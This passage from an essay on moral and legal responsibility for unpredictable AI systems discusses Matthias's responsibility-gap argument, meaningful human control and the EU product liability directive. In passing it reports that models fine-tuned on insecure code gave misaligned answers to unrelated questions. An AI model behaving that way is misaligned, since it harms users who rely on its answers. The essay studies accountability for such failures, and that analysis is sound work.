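3. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do.
4. Therefore neither of them is responsible for what it does.

If neither the makers nor the machine can bear responsibility for behaviour the makers could not foresee, nobody does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up machines that can behave this way, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

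The argument draws on how people usually divide responsibility for machines. The manufacturer of an ordinary lift can write a manual that lists what each button does. The operator answers for the results if the lift works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for them if the brakes fail. But nobody can write a complete manual for a lift that keeps changing its own rules for answering calls.

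Matthias had in mind machines that change while in use, as a spam filter does when it learns from its users. A frozen classifier does not change, so its maker can find out how it will label any image by running it on that image. If the third premise means that prediction is impossible in principle, it is false for frozen models.

A defender of the argument could reply, correctly, that the maker still can't run every image or know which ones will arrive, but the excuse then depends on how hard a particular failure was to find. Whisper's tendency to output text when nobody speaks was easy to find. The differences between copies of the retinal model were harder to find, but a maker that expected clinics to buy a new camera could have tested for them. The misaligned answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code were harder still to foresee, and researchers found them by accident.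 Matthias's argument is most persuasive for failures like this, even though the model was frozen when the researchers questioned it.

### How much a maker has to foresee

The second premise doesn't specify what the maker must be able to predict. If it means every output, it is too strict. Someone who drops a brick from a bridge onto a busy road can't tell which car it will hit, but that doesn't excuse them. If it means how often the machine will fail, makers can often predict this from a held-out test, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution. If the distribution shifts, makers may be unable to predict even the failure rate, so the argument still has some force in that case.

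The kind of harm is more specific than an overall error rate but more general than a single output. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when such a system causes harm that nobody foresaw. The answer depends partly on how one describes the harm. Every maker can foresee that "the system will make a mistake", but hardly anyone could foresee that "the system will take a bag of crisps for a gun". A description between these, such as "the detector will sometimes take a harmless object for a gun", is useful because it is specific enough for someone to take precautions. A maker who foresees this can insist that a person check each alert before armed police set out.

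On this view, as knowledge of a behaviour spreads, makers gradually lose the excuse that they could not foresee it. The first team to find that fine-tuning a model on insecure code worsens its other answers could fairly call the effect a surprise, but a company that does the same today can read about it beforehand. Similarly, Waymo had already recalled its cars for entering closed freeway lanes when they did so again in autumn 2026, so any judgement of the company has to consider whether its repairs and its return to the freeways were reasonable.

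### Releasing something known to be unpredictable

Another objection concerns the first premise. A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but people still blame the driver for not stopping when tired. Similarly, a maker who can't control a model's answer does control whether to release the model, to whom, and with what limits. This also applies to machines that learn while in use, because the maker chose to let them keep learning rather than freeze their weights.

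The objection shows that unpredictability doesn't automatically excuse a maker, but not that releasing an unpredictable product is wrong. Doctors give patients new medicines without knowing who will have a bad reaction. Waymo can't predict every mistake its cars will make, but the cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) warn against relying only on such totals, because they leave out individual rights and how fairly the risks are spread. A pedestrian hurt by a driverless car may never have ridden in one.

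The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare learning machines to bridges, which sometimes collapse although everyone took all reasonable precautions. People accept that nobody is to blame for such a collapse. Simpson and Müller argue that society can accept the same for learning machines if their makers reduce the total risk, minimise the risk to each person, and keep failures as rare as is technologically feasible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* likewise argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem.

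Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this argument nearly assumes what it should prove, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI. Evidence from repeated training runs supports them, since copies of one classifier can score the same on the usual test but differ widely on pixelated images. A bridge engineer can check a design against established standards, but it is unclear how many such tests a careful AI maker must run. This difficulty may be temporary, because the plans the FDA authorises for changes to medical devices already specify tests that an updated model must pass.

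### Control held by an organisation

Matthias's argument is also weaker if control can belong to a group. No single Waymo employee controlled how the cars behaved around school buses, but together the staff had information and powers that none of them had alone. The company's monitoring detected an incident, engineers traced the cause, and the company installed a repair in 3,067 cars.

But a group can also make it harder to find anyone to blame. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies had it long before machine learning. A driverless car may involve a manufacturer, a software supplier, a machine-learning company, other drivers who supply data, and several public agencies, and each can truthfully say that it controlled only part of the result.

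One remedy is to assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies providing general-purpose AI models must assign four responsibilities for serious, large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, computing power and access to information. Wiener's bottle manufacturer lacked that access. Assigning a risk to someone makes it harder for everyone to claim that it was somebody else's job, though it doesn't help that person predict a model's answers.

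### Four gaps and meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A crash that someone could have avoided, but that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own decisions to one another | A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis made with an AI system |
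| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's undisclosed software |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of a duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager who considers only a product's technical benefits |

Only the first of these gaps depends directly on foresight. A perfectly predictable program could leave the other three open. For example, some US states used contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors were unable or unwilling to explain its mistakes. Predicting the software's behaviour better would not have helped a claimant who wanted to know why their payments had stopped.

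Culpability gaps matter partly because the people who build and run a system have less reason to make it safe if they can usually find an excuse. Victims are also less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

To address all four gaps, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for meaningful human control, an idea Santoni de Sio had developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. It applies to the whole arrangement of machines, people and institutions, and it has two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to predict every output. The first, called tracking, is that the system's behaviour must respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. The second is that the behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

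A gun detector meets the tracking condition only if its alerts depend on whether there is a gun. A classifier that identifies cows by the grass beneath them doesn't meet it, even if it scores perfectly on held-out data. Engineers usually can't confirm from familiar data that a large model responds to the right features, so they can aim for tracking without knowing whether they have achieved it. They can more easily check whether somebody reviews the alerts, understands how often they are false, and can stop the response in time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci outline the proposal and leave its details to later work.

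### What the EU product liability directive requires

Manufacturers can be legally liable for a system's behaviour whether or not they had control of it in Matthias's sense. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), they must compensate people for damage caused by defective products even if no one was at fault. The directive covers software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

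Directive (EU) 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left a product first sold on that day covered by neither this directive nor its 1985 predecessor. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to 8 December.

Four of the directive's recitals deal with behaviour a maker did not foresee. Recitals explain the purpose of a law, while its articles contain the binding rules. The table compares these recitals, as they appear in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), with the matching articles.

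| Subject | Recital | Matching articles |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected behaviour | 32: a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes | 7(2)(c): courts must consider any ability to continue learning when they decide whether a product is defective |
| Continued learning | 40: if learning substantially modifies a product, the product counts as new from that moment | 4(18) defines a substantial modification, and 17(1)(b) restarts the ten-year limit on claims; neither mentions learning |
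| Continuing control | 50: manufacturers remain liable for later defects that come from software or machine-learning algorithms within their control | 4(5) defines control, and 11(2) removes the defence that the defect arose after sale |
| Undiscoverable defects | 52: manufacturers escape liability if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect | 11(1)(e) contains this defence, and 18 lets member states exclude it |

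Under Recital 32, the manufacturer of a product that learns after release should remain liable, but Article 7 only makes the ability to learn one of nine circumstances that a court must weigh. A frozen model comes under the article's general test of whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect.

The directive defines control in almost the opposite way to Matthias. A manufacturer controls a product for as long as it can supply software updates, which let it correct the product. A company that can update a learning machine remotely therefore controls it in the legal sense, even if nobody there can predict what the machine will do next.

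Failing to foresee a change can weaken a manufacturer's defence. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both raises the risk or alters the hazard and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment. If such a modification happened within the manufacturer's control, the company can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold.

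Suppose a clinic in Europe buys a retinal-screening device and later a new type of camera. The device misses a patient's disease in a photograph from that camera, and the patient loses sight in one eye. The patient must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once the patient has shown that it is likely, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the model works.

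The manufacturer might answer that none of its staff had thought to test that camera. This would not establish the defence in Article 11(1)(e), which depends on what the most advanced accessible knowledge could reveal, not on what the company knew. If anyone could have found the fault by running the model on photographs from the new camera, the defence should fail. The defence is more plausible for a fault like the effect of insecure code before researchers discovered it. Courts will still have to decide whether a company that can update its product loses the defence once researchers publish the fault, because Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product was released "or" while the manufacturer controlled it, and recital 52 mentions only the period of control.

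Foresight does matter when the court decides whether the device was defective, because the directive has it consider the device's reasonably foreseeable use. If the instructions named one camera and few clinics would try another, the manufacturer could argue that the device was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The manufacturer is then responsible for foreseeing how customers will use the device, which is often easier than predicting how the model will behave.

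The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to property, and the loss of data, with exceptions for property and data in professional use. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss don't qualify by themselves. If Whisper added a violent sentence to a transcript and the speaker lost a job over it, the speaker would need another legal basis for a claim.

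A manufacturer is also exempt if it never put the product on the market or into service. This matters because recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who answers for harm during testing, as *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament over whether to bring such rules back. One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, and said nobody would call such a charger innovative.

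### Why paying for harm does not settle blame

Recital 2 justifies liability without fault as a fair way to share the risks of modern technology. A company that sells thousands of devices can spread the cost of an injury through its prices or an insurance policy, while an injured patient can't. This reasoning applies equally to careful and careless manufacturers, so a court can order a manufacturer to pay without finding that anyone did wrong.

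A manufacturer's liability therefore does not always match the blame it deserves. A manufacturer may test a device on every camera its engineers can find and still have to compensate a patient whose clinic uses a rare one, though few people would blame those engineers. Another manufacturer may discover before release that its device fails with a common camera and sell it anyway. If clinics notice the problem before any patient is harmed, the company owes nothing under the directive, but its managers still deserve blame.

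Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the hope that new liability rules will close responsibility gaps by themselves. Blame has purposes that compensation doesn't serve, such as expressing condemnation and upholding shared standards. Insurance can cover a company's damages but not a manager's guilt. A company may also treat payments as an ordinary cost of business.

Liability without fault can correct some of the bad incentives that a culpability gap creates. Suppose stress tests cost €200,000 and would reduce the chance of a €10 million payout from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is €400,000, so a company has reason to run the tests even if nobody would blame it for skipping them. It has this reason only if it expects victims to notice the harm and bring claims.

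Whether someone deserves blame depends on what they intended, could have foreseen and could have prevented. A court can award compensation under the directive without examining any of this, although a case may bring it to light. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can obtain relevant evidence from the manufacturer, which might include pre-release test records. If those records show that engineers had seen the device fail on the new camera and managers released it without a warning, the patient has good reason to blame the managers as well as to claim compensation from the company.
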